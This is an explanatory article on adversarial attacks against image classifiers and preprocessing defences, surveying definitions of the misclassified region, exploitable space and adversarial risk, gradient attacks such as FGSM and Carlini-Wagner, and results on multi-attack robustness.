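# The Misclassified Region of a Classifier and How a Preprocessing Defence Can Shrink It

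## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and preprocessing defences

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on classifiers and defences against them. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input without changing the classifier, often so slightly that a human would not notice, until the classifier returns a wrong label. A preprocessing defence also leaves the classifier unchanged, but adds a second program that cleans each input before the classifier receives it, for example by compressing an image or removing noise from it. How far this cleaning can reduce the errors open to an attacker is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

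### Classifiers, data and accuracy

A classifier C is a function from a set X of inputs to a set Y of labels, written C: X → Y. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour picture of 221 by 221 pixels has 146,523 of them. A neural network usually computes a probability for every label, and C(x) is the label with the highest probability. The ground truth, y(x), is the correct label for x. Most random lists of numbers look like television static and have no correct label. *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* (Nguyen, Wang and Sinha, 2017) therefore restricts X to legitimate images, which excludes garbage and ambiguous pictures.

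The data distribution, P, assigns each set of inputs the probability that a natural input (one that no attacker has altered) belongs to it. The accuracy of C is one minus the probability of the set of inputs that C misclassifies. Nobody knows P for photographs, so developers estimate accuracy as the fraction of correct answers on a test set, labelled examples kept out of training.

This definition weights every input by how often it occurs, so errors on rare inputs count for almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a classifier can have high accuracy even when its predictions in low-probability regions are wrong. A test set will contain few or none of those inputs.

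High accuracy alone puts no limit on how near a classifier's errors are to the inputs it gets right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which first described adversarial inputs for deep image classifiers, suggested that these inputs might have extremely low probability and yet lie near virtually every test case, as fractions lie among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns this comparison into a toy classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every fraction. A number drawn at random from a smooth distribution is a fraction with probability zero, so the classifier's accuracy is 100%. But an attacker who can shift the number by any amount, however tiny, can always reach an error. The same paper points out that the comparison gives no reason why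 a trained network would adopt such a strange rule.

Real networks show a similar gap. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and measured 99.45% accuracy on the test images. Accuracy fell to 0.72% after a simple attack altered those images.

### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. Most of the technical literature studies a narrower case, in which the attacker is given a natural input that the classifier handles correctly and may change it only a little.

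*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) includes an example of the narrow case. The OverFeat network, a classifier with 1,000 labels, labelled the original photograph "agama", a kind of lizard, with probability 0.99. After the researchers added a perturbation of magnitude 1/255, the network gave "rock crab" a probability of 0.93 and "agama" 0.00006.

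The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used distances. A change that is much larger than another under one distance can be much smaller under a different one. The table compares two changes to images whose values run from 0 to 1, with figures calculated by simple arithmetic.

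| Distance | What it measures | Every value in a 221 × 221 colour image moves by 1/255 | One greyscale pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change to any one value | 0.004 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean distance: the square root of the summed squared changes | 1.5 | 1 |
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 48,841 | 1 |

A value of ε is therefore meaningful only once the distance is fixed. None of the three distances matches human perception well. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Nguyen and colleagues use the Euclidean distance in their definitions but report that it did not capture visual similarity well enough in their experiments.

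Gilmer and colleagues go further and doubt that a small budget describes many real attackers. Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will accept obvious changes as long as they can watch the fight. So ε is an assumption about the attacker, and a guarantee based on it doesn't cover attackers who make larger changes.

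Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker acts only after deployment and only through the inputs, but can read the network's weights, the numbers set during training. This is a common assumption, and it makes the next three attacks possible.

### Three ways to compute an attack

All three attacks use gradients. Training uses a loss, J, which grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that value increased.

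The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step: it moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In symbols,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label.

Such small steps work because their effects add up. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. If every value changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For the 146,523 values of the picture above and an ε of 1/255, that is about 575 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial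 inputs, rejecting earlier explanations based on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step many times with a smaller step size, moving the result back inside the permitted region around the original input whenever it leaves. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly and conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

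The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier give an input x a wrong label chosen by the attacker, with no preset limit on the size of δ. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives x + δ the chosen label. It tries different values of the constant c to find the smallest one for which the attack succeeds.

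A successful attack proves that an error exists near the input, but a failed one proves little, since the search may have missed an error. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and that only a proof can give a lower bound. A certificate is such a proof for a single input, showing that no change within a stated distance alters the prediction.

### Preprocessors

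A preprocessor D is a function that alters each input before it reaches the classifier C. The defended classifier C∘D applies the unchanged C to the output of D, so (C∘D)(x) = C(D(x)).

Image compression is the simplest example. Dziugaite and colleagues reasoned that most image collections consist of JPG files, that an adversarial perturbation almost certainly takes a picture outside the set of images that JPG compression produces, and that compressing it again might bring it back. This worked for the lizard, and after compression the network gave "agama" a probability of 0.96. Across a validation set of ImageNet photographs, FGSM with a magnitude of 1/255 lowered the average probability of the network's original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it only to just over 0.4. At magnitudes of 5/255 and 10/255, compression barely helped. It also lowered the average probability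 on untouched images, as any preprocessor may.

As a control, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that compression makes to adversarial images, shuffled them among the pixels, and added the result to the images as noise. The images stayed adversarial, so the benefit of compression came from the structure of its changes and not only from their size.

A second kind of preprocessor is a learned denoiser. Nguyen and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on clean images and attacked copies of them. The loss penalises both the distance between the output and the clean image and a wrong label from C on that output. They kept the weights of C fixed.

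The third example uses a diffusion model, a generative model that produces images by removing random noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add a limited amount of noise to the incoming image, use the model to remove it, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation but not so much that the picture's content is lost too. Because the noise is random, the same image can come out differently each time, so this D is strictly a different function for each draw of the noise.

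Operators have practical reasons to prefer a defence that leaves the trained model unchanged. The main alternative is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, object that the result depends on which attack generated the examples, and that generating them and training on a larger set takes a lot of computation. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs.

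A company that uses someone else's classifier through an online service cannot change its weights, so retraining is not an option. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) includes experiments on such services, with a denoiser placed in front of the classifier. JPEG compression requires even less from the operator. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), which also proposes it as a defence, points out that most operating systems already include JPEG and that using it requires no knowledge of the model or the attack.

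### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because a fixed attack procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples from it and train against them. In practice, defenders usually deploy a defence first, and attackers then study it.

Let A(C, x) be the input that attack A produces from x when it targets the classifier C. An oblivious attack ignores the preprocessor D and sends A(C, x) to the defended classifier C∘D. An adaptive attack targets the whole defended classifier and sends A(C∘D, x). The compression results above come from an oblivious attack, since the researchers calculated each perturbation for the network alone and compressed the image afterwards. Machado and colleagues similarly classify attackers by what they know. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier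 but not the defence, and a white-box attacker knows both.

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against new ones. Defensive distillation, which retrains the network instead of preprocessing its input, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% in early tests. Carlini and Wagner then ran their own attacks on the distilled networks and succeeded on every image.

An adaptive attack that uses gradients must also compute them through the preprocessor D, which can be difficult. Machado and colleagues describe defences whose operations have no usable gradient, and randomised defences that make the attacker estimate the gradient wrongly. Nie and colleagues note that computing gradients directly through a diffusion model requires storing every denoising step in memory, so earlier work on similar defences used approximate gradients or gradient-free attacks. In all these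 cases, an attack may fail to find errors that still exist.

### Sets and their probabilities

A set A is a subset of B, written A ⊆ B, if every member of A is also in B. It is a proper subset, written A ⊊ B, if B also has at least one member that A lacks. The union A ∪ B contains everything in A, B or both. P(A) is the probability that a natural input falls in A. If A ⊆ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A proper subset of B can have the same probability as B, because the members it lacks may have probability zero, like the fractions in the toy classifier.

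The preimage of a set S under D, written D⁻¹(S), is the set of all inputs that D sends into S. For example, the inputs that C∘D labels "cat" are the preimage under D of the inputs that C labels "cat". A preimage can be larger or smaller than S. Let the inputs be the numbers 1 to 6, all equally likely, and let D round odd numbers up to the next even number and leave even numbers unchanged. The preimage of {2} is {1, 2}, and the preimage of {1} is empty.

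Suppose that each pair of numbers that D merges has the same ground truth. If the only error of C is at 1, the defended classifier makes no errors, because D sends nothing to 1. If the only error is at 2, the defended classifier is wrong at both 1 and 2, and the probability of an error doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. The two cases differ only in the position of the error. Nguyen and colleagues gave a short proof that a preprocessor that meets certain conditions shrinks the set of errors. When does putting D in front of C shrink the set of errors that an attacker can use?

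## Definitions of the misclassified region and the exploitable space

To answer that question, one must first decide which inputs count as errors that an attacker can use. Nguyen and colleagues define two sets for this purpose. The misclassified region, M_C, contains every input in X to which C gives a label other than the ground truth:

M_C = {x ∈ X : C(x) ≠ y(x)}.

Accuracy is therefore 1 − P(M_C). The exploitable space, E_(C,ε), adds every input that lies within the attacker's budget of an error:

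E_(C,ε) = M_C ∪ {x ∈ X : dist(x, M_C) ≤ ε},

where dist(x, M_C) is the smallest distance between x and any member of M_C. Existing errors belong to the exploitable space because an attacker can use them as they are. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign image that C already gets wrong, which would fool a self-driving car without any alteration. They define robustness as 1 − P(E_(C,ε)), the probability that a natural input is neither an error nor close to one.

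For example, suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the correct label is "high" for numbers of 0.5 or more and "low" for the rest. The classifier C labels only numbers of 0.6 or more "high". Its misclassified region runs from 0.5 up to 0.6, so C's accuracy is 90%. With ε = 0.05, the exploitable space runs from 0.45 up to 0.65, and robustness is 80%.

### How robustness depends on the errors

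Robustness can never exceed accuracy. M_C is a subset of E_(C,ε), so P(M_C) ≤ P(E_(C,ε)), and subtracting both from one reverses the inequality. The two are equal when the inputs added by the enlargement have probability zero, as they would in the example if no natural input fell just below 0.5 or just above 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues call robustness a strictly stronger concept than accuracy, which is true in the sense that high robustness guarantees high accuracy but not the reverse.

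Shrinking the misclassified region can't make robustness worse. If every error of a new classifier C′ is also an error of C, then each input is at least as far from the errors of C′ as from those of C. The exploitable space of C′ therefore lies inside that of C, for any budget and any distribution P. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that C′ is more robust, which doesn't always follow. Suppose C′ corrects most of the errors in the example and is wrong only from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.59 to 0.60. Accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, but every number from 0.45 up to 0.65 is still within 0.05 of an error, so robustness stays at 80%. An input leaves the exploitable space only if the repair corrects every error within the budget's distance of it.

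Robustness also depends on the input distribution P. Nguyen and colleagues note that a classifier can have 100% robustness and still make errors, if those errors lie deep inside a region where natural inputs never occur. Only an empty misclassified region gives 100% robustness under every distribution. If the natural inputs change after deployment, some may fall near errors that were previously out of reach.

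Neither the misclassified region nor the exploitable space depends on what an attacker can find. Nguyen and colleagues, like most other researchers, report accuracy on attacked test images. That accuracy therefore equals robustness only if the attack finds every error within its budget.

### Three tests of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use the same enlarged set and call M_C the error region. Their error-region risk is the probability that some input x′ within the budget of a natural input x has C(x′) ≠ y(x′). Apart from a technicality at the edge of the set, this risk equals P(E_(C,ε)), or one minus the robustness defined by Nguyen and colleagues. Diochnos and colleagues instead define robustness as the average distance from a natural input to the error region, which is 0.205 in the example.

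Their paper also sorts the definitions in earlier work by what researchers compare with the prediction on the altered input, C(x′):

- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ C(x), so the label on the altered input differs from the label that C gave the original.
- Corrupted instance: the attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y(x), so the label on the altered input differs from the correct label of the original.
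- Error region: the attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y(x′), so the label on the altered input is wrong for the altered input itself.

Two conditions make these tests agree. If C classifies the original x correctly, then C(x) = y(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests are the same. If no permitted change alters the correct label, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, then y(x′) = y(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region tests are the same. Both conditions hold when C classifies an image correctly and the perturbation is too faint for a person to see.

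The number-line example breaks both conditions. The table lists, for ε = 0.05, the inputs from which an attack can succeed under each test.

| Natural input x | Label from C | Correct label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 up to 0.50 | low | low | no | no | yes |
| 0.50 up to 0.55 | low | high | no | yes | yes |
| 0.55 up to 0.60 | low | high | yes | yes | yes |
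| 0.60 up to 0.65 | high | high | yes | yes | yes |
| Total probability | | | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

C correctly labels x = 0.47 "low". If an attacker moves x to 0.51, the correct label becomes "high", but C still gives "low". Only the error-region test counts this as an error. The prediction-change test has a different flaw, because it counts moving x from 0.57, where C is wrong, to 0.61, where C is right, as a successful attack.

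The tests give different risks even for a perfect classifier. If C had the correct cut-off of 0.5, it would make no errors and the error-region risk would be zero at any budget. The other two tests would still give a risk of 0.10, because an attacker can push any number close to 0.5 across the cut-off. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that under the corrupted-instance definition a risk of zero is possible only if natural inputs of the two classes lie at least 2ε apart. In many tasks, some inputs of different classes are closer together than that.

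Diochnos and colleagues want the error region to be the default definition, and accept the other two as ways of estimating it when the correct label of x′ is unknown. The label is nearly always unknown in practice, because a test set has labels only for its original images. Nguyen and colleagues define robustness with the error region, but they also estimate it when they train their denoiser, by giving each attacked image the label of the image it came from.

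### A case where the tests differ fivefold

Diochnos and colleagues studied how far the definitions can diverge using strings of 100 bits, all equally likely. The correct label comes from a hidden monotone conjunction, a rule that names some of the positions and outputs 1 if all of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm sees labelled strings and produces its own conjunction. The distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ.

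One of the algorithms, FIND-S, starts with a rule that includes all 100 positions. Whenever it receives a string with the label 1, it drops the positions where that string has a 0. Each run used 7,232 random strings, and the results are averages over 500 runs for each length of the hidden rule. If the hidden rule includes 20 positions, only about one random string in a million has the label 1. FIND-S then almost never receives one, so its rule almost always keeps all 100 positions, but that rule is still right on all but about one string in a million.

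For hidden rules of 20 positions or more, an attacker had to flip about 50 bits on average under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests. Under the error-region test, the average was about half the length of the hidden rule, or about 10 bits for a rule of 20 positions. With a rule of that length, a typical string has a 0 in about ten of the 20 positions that matter and in about 40 of the other 80. Flipping the ten changes the correct label to 1, but the learned rule still outputs 0 because of the other 40, so ten flips produce an error. The other two tests require the learned rule to output 1, so the attacker would have to flip all 50.

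The same paper proves bounds that match this result. If the learned rule depends on k positions, the average distance under the prediction-change test is exactly k/2 + 2^(−k), regardless of the hidden rule's length. Under the error-region test, the average distance is at most one more than the length of the shorter rule, unless the two rules are identical. In that case there are no errors, so the distance is infinite.

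The gap also depends on the learning algorithm. A second algorithm, the swapping algorithm, produced rules of at most eight positions, never longer than the hidden rule. With those rules, the three averages were almost equal when the hidden rule had 20 positions or more, because changing a short rule's output to 1 usually leaves the longer hidden rule's output at 0. These results therefore prove that the definitions can diverge widely, but they don't provide an estimate of the gap for images. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems, which include limits on every classifier of uniformly random bit strings, do not cover distributions that generate images or voices.

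### The ε-robust region

It is also possible to leave the ground truth out entirely. Moon, An and Song (2022), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, consider a person who uploads a photograph while an attacker intercepts and alters it on the way. The person can act first, by changing the photograph slightly so that it becomes harder to attack. To describe where such a photograph should end up, the researchers define the ε-robust region of a classifier:

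R_ε(C) = {x ∈ X : C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ within ε of x}.

One region consists of the inputs around which the classifier's prediction is constant. The prediction-change risk is the probability that an input falls outside this region. Checking whether an input is in the region requires the classifier but no correct labels.

A classifier's prediction can stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of an input and still be wrong. In the number-line example, the ε-robust region includes the numbers from 0.50 up to 0.55, all of which C mislabels. If a classifier labels every picture "cat", its ε-robust region is all of X. Moon and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement that the altered photograph receive its correct label. But uploaded photographs usually carry no label, so their algorithm uses the classifier's prediction on the original. If that prediction is wrong, the algorithm will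 protect a wrong label.

A certificate for an input x is a proof that x belongs to R_ε(C). To conclude that x also lies outside the exploitable space, one must know that C classifies x correctly and that truth proximity holds throughout the permitted distance. Test labels show whether the classification is correct, but truth proximity is usually an assumption.

### When people relabel the altered images

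Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that assumption on the MNIST digits. They looked for what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered within the budget so that they show a different digit while the classifier's prediction stays the same. The number 0.47 moved to 0.51 is an example of this kind, which only the error-region test can detect.

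For each test image, the researchers' automated attack searched the dataset for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the test image to resemble it. The researchers made 100 altered images for each of several limits on how much an image could change. One researcher also altered 50 test images by hand in a simple image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

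When pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and each could change by at most 0.4, the automated attack changed the digit in 37% of cases and the handmade alterations did so in 88%. At a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on the remaining two.

The researchers then tested a certified classifier. Its developers had proved that it gives the test label to at least 87% of test images, no matter how an attacker alters them within the 0.4 limit. On the 100 automatically altered images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, they matched the people's labels 12% of the time.

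The proof is correct, but it bounds the corrupted-instance risk, which is at most 13% on the test set. The error-region risk is much higher if the people's labels are the ground truth, because each image on which the classifier and the people disagree is then an error within the allowed distance of a natural digit. The risk is then at least 37% on the sample of 100 and at least 88% on the handmade sample. These samples are small, and a researcher chose the handmade changes to alter the digit. But the error-region definition requires only that such a change exist, so changes a person makes with an image editor are legitimate evidence.

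Greater stability made the problem worse. On the successful automated alterations at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network's labels matched the people's 51% of the time. The labels from Binary-ABS, a model designed to withstand small changes, matched only 8% of the time, despite its 60% accuracy under conventional attacks of the same size.

How far this carries over to other images depends on the budget. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it is the only vision dataset on which models withstand such large changes. Budgets for photographs are usually much smaller, which makes truth proximity a safer assumption, but it can still fail. The researchers cite a change of 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet label. The problem is also hard to fix with a better distance measure. They prove that constructing a distance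 that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could use that distance to label each new input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Inputs without a correct label

All of these definitions except the prediction-change test and the ε-robust region need a ground truth, which is why Nguyen and colleagues leave television static out of X. Tramèr and colleagues keep all possible inputs but assume a labelling oracle, a function that returns either an input's true label or a "garbage" mark. An altered image that the oracle marks as garbage doesn't count as an invariance-based example.

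Without a rule like this, the misclassified region would be of little use for judging preprocessors. A classifier with ten digit labels must give one of them to every grid of pixels, including static. If every label for static counted as an error, M_C would contain almost all possible grids, and no preprocessor could remove them, because C∘D must also return a digit.

Leaving inputs out of X has drawbacks. Somebody must decide which images are legitimate, and people don't always agree. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, evaluators reached no consensus on some of the altered digits. The definition of Nguyen and colleagues doesn't cover an attack that uses such an ambiguous image, even if the classifier's response does harm.

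X must still be much wider than the data that developers collect. Tramèr and colleagues note that people agree on the label of many inputs that never occur in the data distribution. MNIST digits, for instance, are centred and straightened, so a legible digit in a corner of the picture may have probability zero. Attacks often produce such inputs, so if X contained only inputs that occur naturally, most adversarial inputs would not count as errors.

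### Enlarged sets without a probability

In a continuous space, P assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable sets. These are usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set whose enlargement by ε is not Borel. If M_C were such a set, P(E_(C,ε)) might be undefined.

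Part of the difficulty is that "within ε" has two meanings. One enlargement of a set contains every x at distance ε or less from some member. The other contains every x whose distance to the set, defined as the greatest lower bound of its distances to the members, is at most ε. For the set of numbers greater than 0 and up to 1, −ε belongs only to the second enlargement, because the set has members arbitrarily close to 0 but does not contain 0. In the earlier example, 0.65 is a borderline case of the same kind, since C is right at exactly 0.6. The second enlargement is always measurable, but it includes inputs from which an attacker would need slightly more than the budget. Diochnos and colleagues require an actual x′ within the budget. Nguyen and colleagues refer to the lowest dissimilarity, which leaves the borderline cases open.

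Pydi and Jog offer two remedies. The first extends P to the universal completion of the Borel sets, a larger family that contains the enlargement of every Borel set. The second applies to Euclidean space, where enlarging any set that has a well-defined volume gives another such set. There the two enlargements differ only by a set of volume zero, so they have the same probability whenever P has a density, that is, whenever every set of volume zero has probability zero. Their probabilities can differ if P puts positive probability on a single borderline value, such as exactly 0.65.

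This issue does not arise for stored images. With 256 levels per colour value, there are finitely many possible images of a given size, so every set of them has a probability, and any non-empty set of errors contains one nearest to a given image. Pydi and Jog grant that ignoring measurability may be harmless in applied research, but report that it has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions in some theoretical work.

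## Dividing the misclassified region by attack family

Nobody can list the members of M_C for a real classifier. With 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, there are about 10^1888 possible MNIST images alone. Researchers know the region mainly through attacks, each of which finds some of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an attack A on a classifier C produces its inputs in a sub-region of M_C, the attack-reachable part M_(C,A). As a set,

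M_(C,A) = {A(C, x) : x ∈ S} ∩ M_C,

where S is the set of inputs that the attacker starts from and the symbol ∩ keeps only what the two sets have in common. Nguyen and colleagues do not specify S, although the size of the reachable part depends on it.

### An attack as a map between distributions

Nguyen and colleagues treat an attack as a map F from each natural input to its attacked version. If natural inputs follow the distribution P, attacked inputs follow the distribution F(P), where the probability of any set is the probability that F sends a natural input into it. Most of F(P) lies inside M_C, but not all, because attacks sometimes fail. FGSM cut the accuracy of their MNIST classifier to 0.72%, so about 99.3% of F(P) lay in M_C, provided that the altered images kept their correct labels.

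They also built an attack directly from this idea by training an autoencoder to turn each image into a similar one that C misclassifies, which makes the network itself a version of F. Their learned denoiser is meant to do the reverse and turn attacked images back into natural ones.

### A cover with gaps

With several attacks A1 to An, the misclassified region is

M_C = M_(C,A1) ∪ … ∪ M_(C,An) ∪ U,

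where the remainder U contains every error that none of the attacks reaches. A partition would divide M_C into pieces that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The reachable parts can overlap, and without U they usually leave gaps.

The number-line classifier from the previous section, which is wrong from 0.50 up to 0.60, shows both problems. Suppose attack A1 subtracts 0.05 from any input that C gets right, and attack A2 subtracts gradually, up to 0.05, and stops at the first error. A1 reaches the errors from 0.55 up to 0.60. A2 reaches only the errors just below 0.60, which A1 also reaches. The errors from 0.50 up to 0.55 are in U, although an attack that added 0.05 would reach them.

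A defence also changes the reachable part. Let a preprocessor D add 0.05 to every input from 0.55 up to 0.60 and leave the rest alone. D corrects every error that A1 could reach, and the defended classifier C∘D is wrong only from 0.50 up to 0.55. But A1 can now start from 0.55 and above, so it can reach all of that remaining interval, which has no point in common with the old reachable part. In this example the new part still lies inside M_C, but a preprocessor that breaks some correct predictions can give an attack targets outside M_C.

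In experiments, S is a finite set of images. For example, one run of an attack on the 10,000 MNIST test images yields at most 10,000 points. If P has a density, any finite set has probability zero, so correcting only those points would not raise accuracy. A defence trained on them is useful only if it also corrects the errors around them.

### High-perturbation and low-perturbation attacks

Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks by how much they change an image. They class FGSM and their own autoencoder as high-perturbation attacks, and the Carlini-Wagner attack as low-perturbation. The table shows the average Euclidean distance they report between original and attacked images, with the equivalent change per pixel value, calculated from that distance, in brackets. Pixel values span a range of 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph has 3,072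 pixel values.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.99 (0.54) | 10.03 (0.18) |
| Autoencoder | 4.43 (0.16) | 2.57 (0.05) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.51 (0.05) | 0.18 (0.003) |

The FGSM figures are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. With the step size of 0.03 given for MNIST, a single FGSM step can move an image by at most 0.84, less than the distance reported for Carlini-Wagner. Either the attack was larger than stated or the distances are on a different scale. The paper also gives no threshold between the two classes, and on MNIST the autoencoder's distance is closer to Carlini-Wagner's than to FGSM's.

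The region is divided by attack family because attacks move inputs by different distances. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the change to the input, so it stops just across the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label switches. FGSM takes a step of fixed size and can land well beyond it. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a low-perturbation attack exposes only a thin layer of the misclassified region. A denoiser trained on its outputs would remove that layer, the attack would find the next one, and this would take a huge number of rounds. A high-perturbation attack would expose a thicker layer each time. They illustrate this with drawings but do not measure the thickness of either layer.

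In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took one MNIST image of a 0 and used three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack to give it each of the nine wrong labels. They then sampled 10,000 points around each attacked image, from a cube extending 0.3 in every direction and limited to valid pixel values. For most of the attacked images, the classifier labelled a majority of the points correctly as 0.

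This fits the idea of a thin layer, but a flat boundary alone would not produce it. If the sampling were symmetric around an error, at most half the points could fall on the correct side of a flat boundary. The boundary may curve around these errors, or the cut-off may have skewed the sampling, since most MNIST pixels are black and can only get lighter.

The same paper contains evidence that the errors extend past the point where the attack stops. Cao and Gong built a classifier that labels an image by majority vote over the sampled points, and targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded against it less than 20% of the time on MNIST. When the attacker doubled the noise, the success rate rose to as much as 64%. The thin layer therefore results from where the attack stops. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue past the boundary, so one algorithm can belong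 to either class of attack.

### Division by distance measure

Researchers more often group attacks by the distance measure used to limit how much an attack can change an image. The usual measure of protection against several groups is union accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under every attack on a list. *S2O* (2026) states that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack on the list. Nearly all of the evidence comes from adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself, so it applies to preprocessors only by analogy.

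Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against L∞ attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. It was 71.0% accurate under these attacks. When they added L1 attacks, which limit the total size of all the changes, its union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under both kinds of attack) fell to 16.4%. When they added small rotations and shifts instead of L1 attacks, it was 8.7%.

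A classifier trained against L1 attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks, but one trained against rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under them. Training against both L∞ and L1 attacks gave a union accuracy of 61.1%. The union accuracy could have reached 66.2% if protecting against one had not weakened protection against the other.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some pairs of attacks can be mutually exclusive. In their artificial task, one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An L∞ attack can shift all the weak features towards the other label, while an L1 attack can reverse the strong one. Every classifier has an average error of at least one half across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They warn that real data are much more complex. The proof also uses the corrupted-instance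 test, and the L∞ attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so it is doubtful that the correct label stays the same.

The same experiments provide direct evidence of a remainder. Tramèr and Boneh combined part of the L∞ budget with part of the rotation budget. On MNIST, a classifier trained against both attacks had a union accuracy of 83.8%, but 62.6% under the mixture. About a fifth of the test images were classified correctly under each attack separately but misclassified when the two were combined. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 attacks made less difference, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, and they proved that it makes none for linear classifiers.

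A broader test, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), gave worse results. It ran nine types of attack, including colour changes and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each on 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each attack, it divided a classifier's accuracy by that of a network trained against that attack alone, and multiplied by 100. The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Every classifier did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because protection against elastic distortions declined while protection against the other attacks improved.

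One response is to update the classifier whenever a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that simply training on the new attack reduces protection against earlier ones. They proved that the difference between a classifier's average loss under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move its logits, the scores from which it computes probabilities. Penalising that movement during training raised union accuracy by 5.48% across L2 attacks, small pixel displacements and colour changes. But the bound depends on how far both attacks move the logits, so it offers no guarantee against an attack that nobody has measured.

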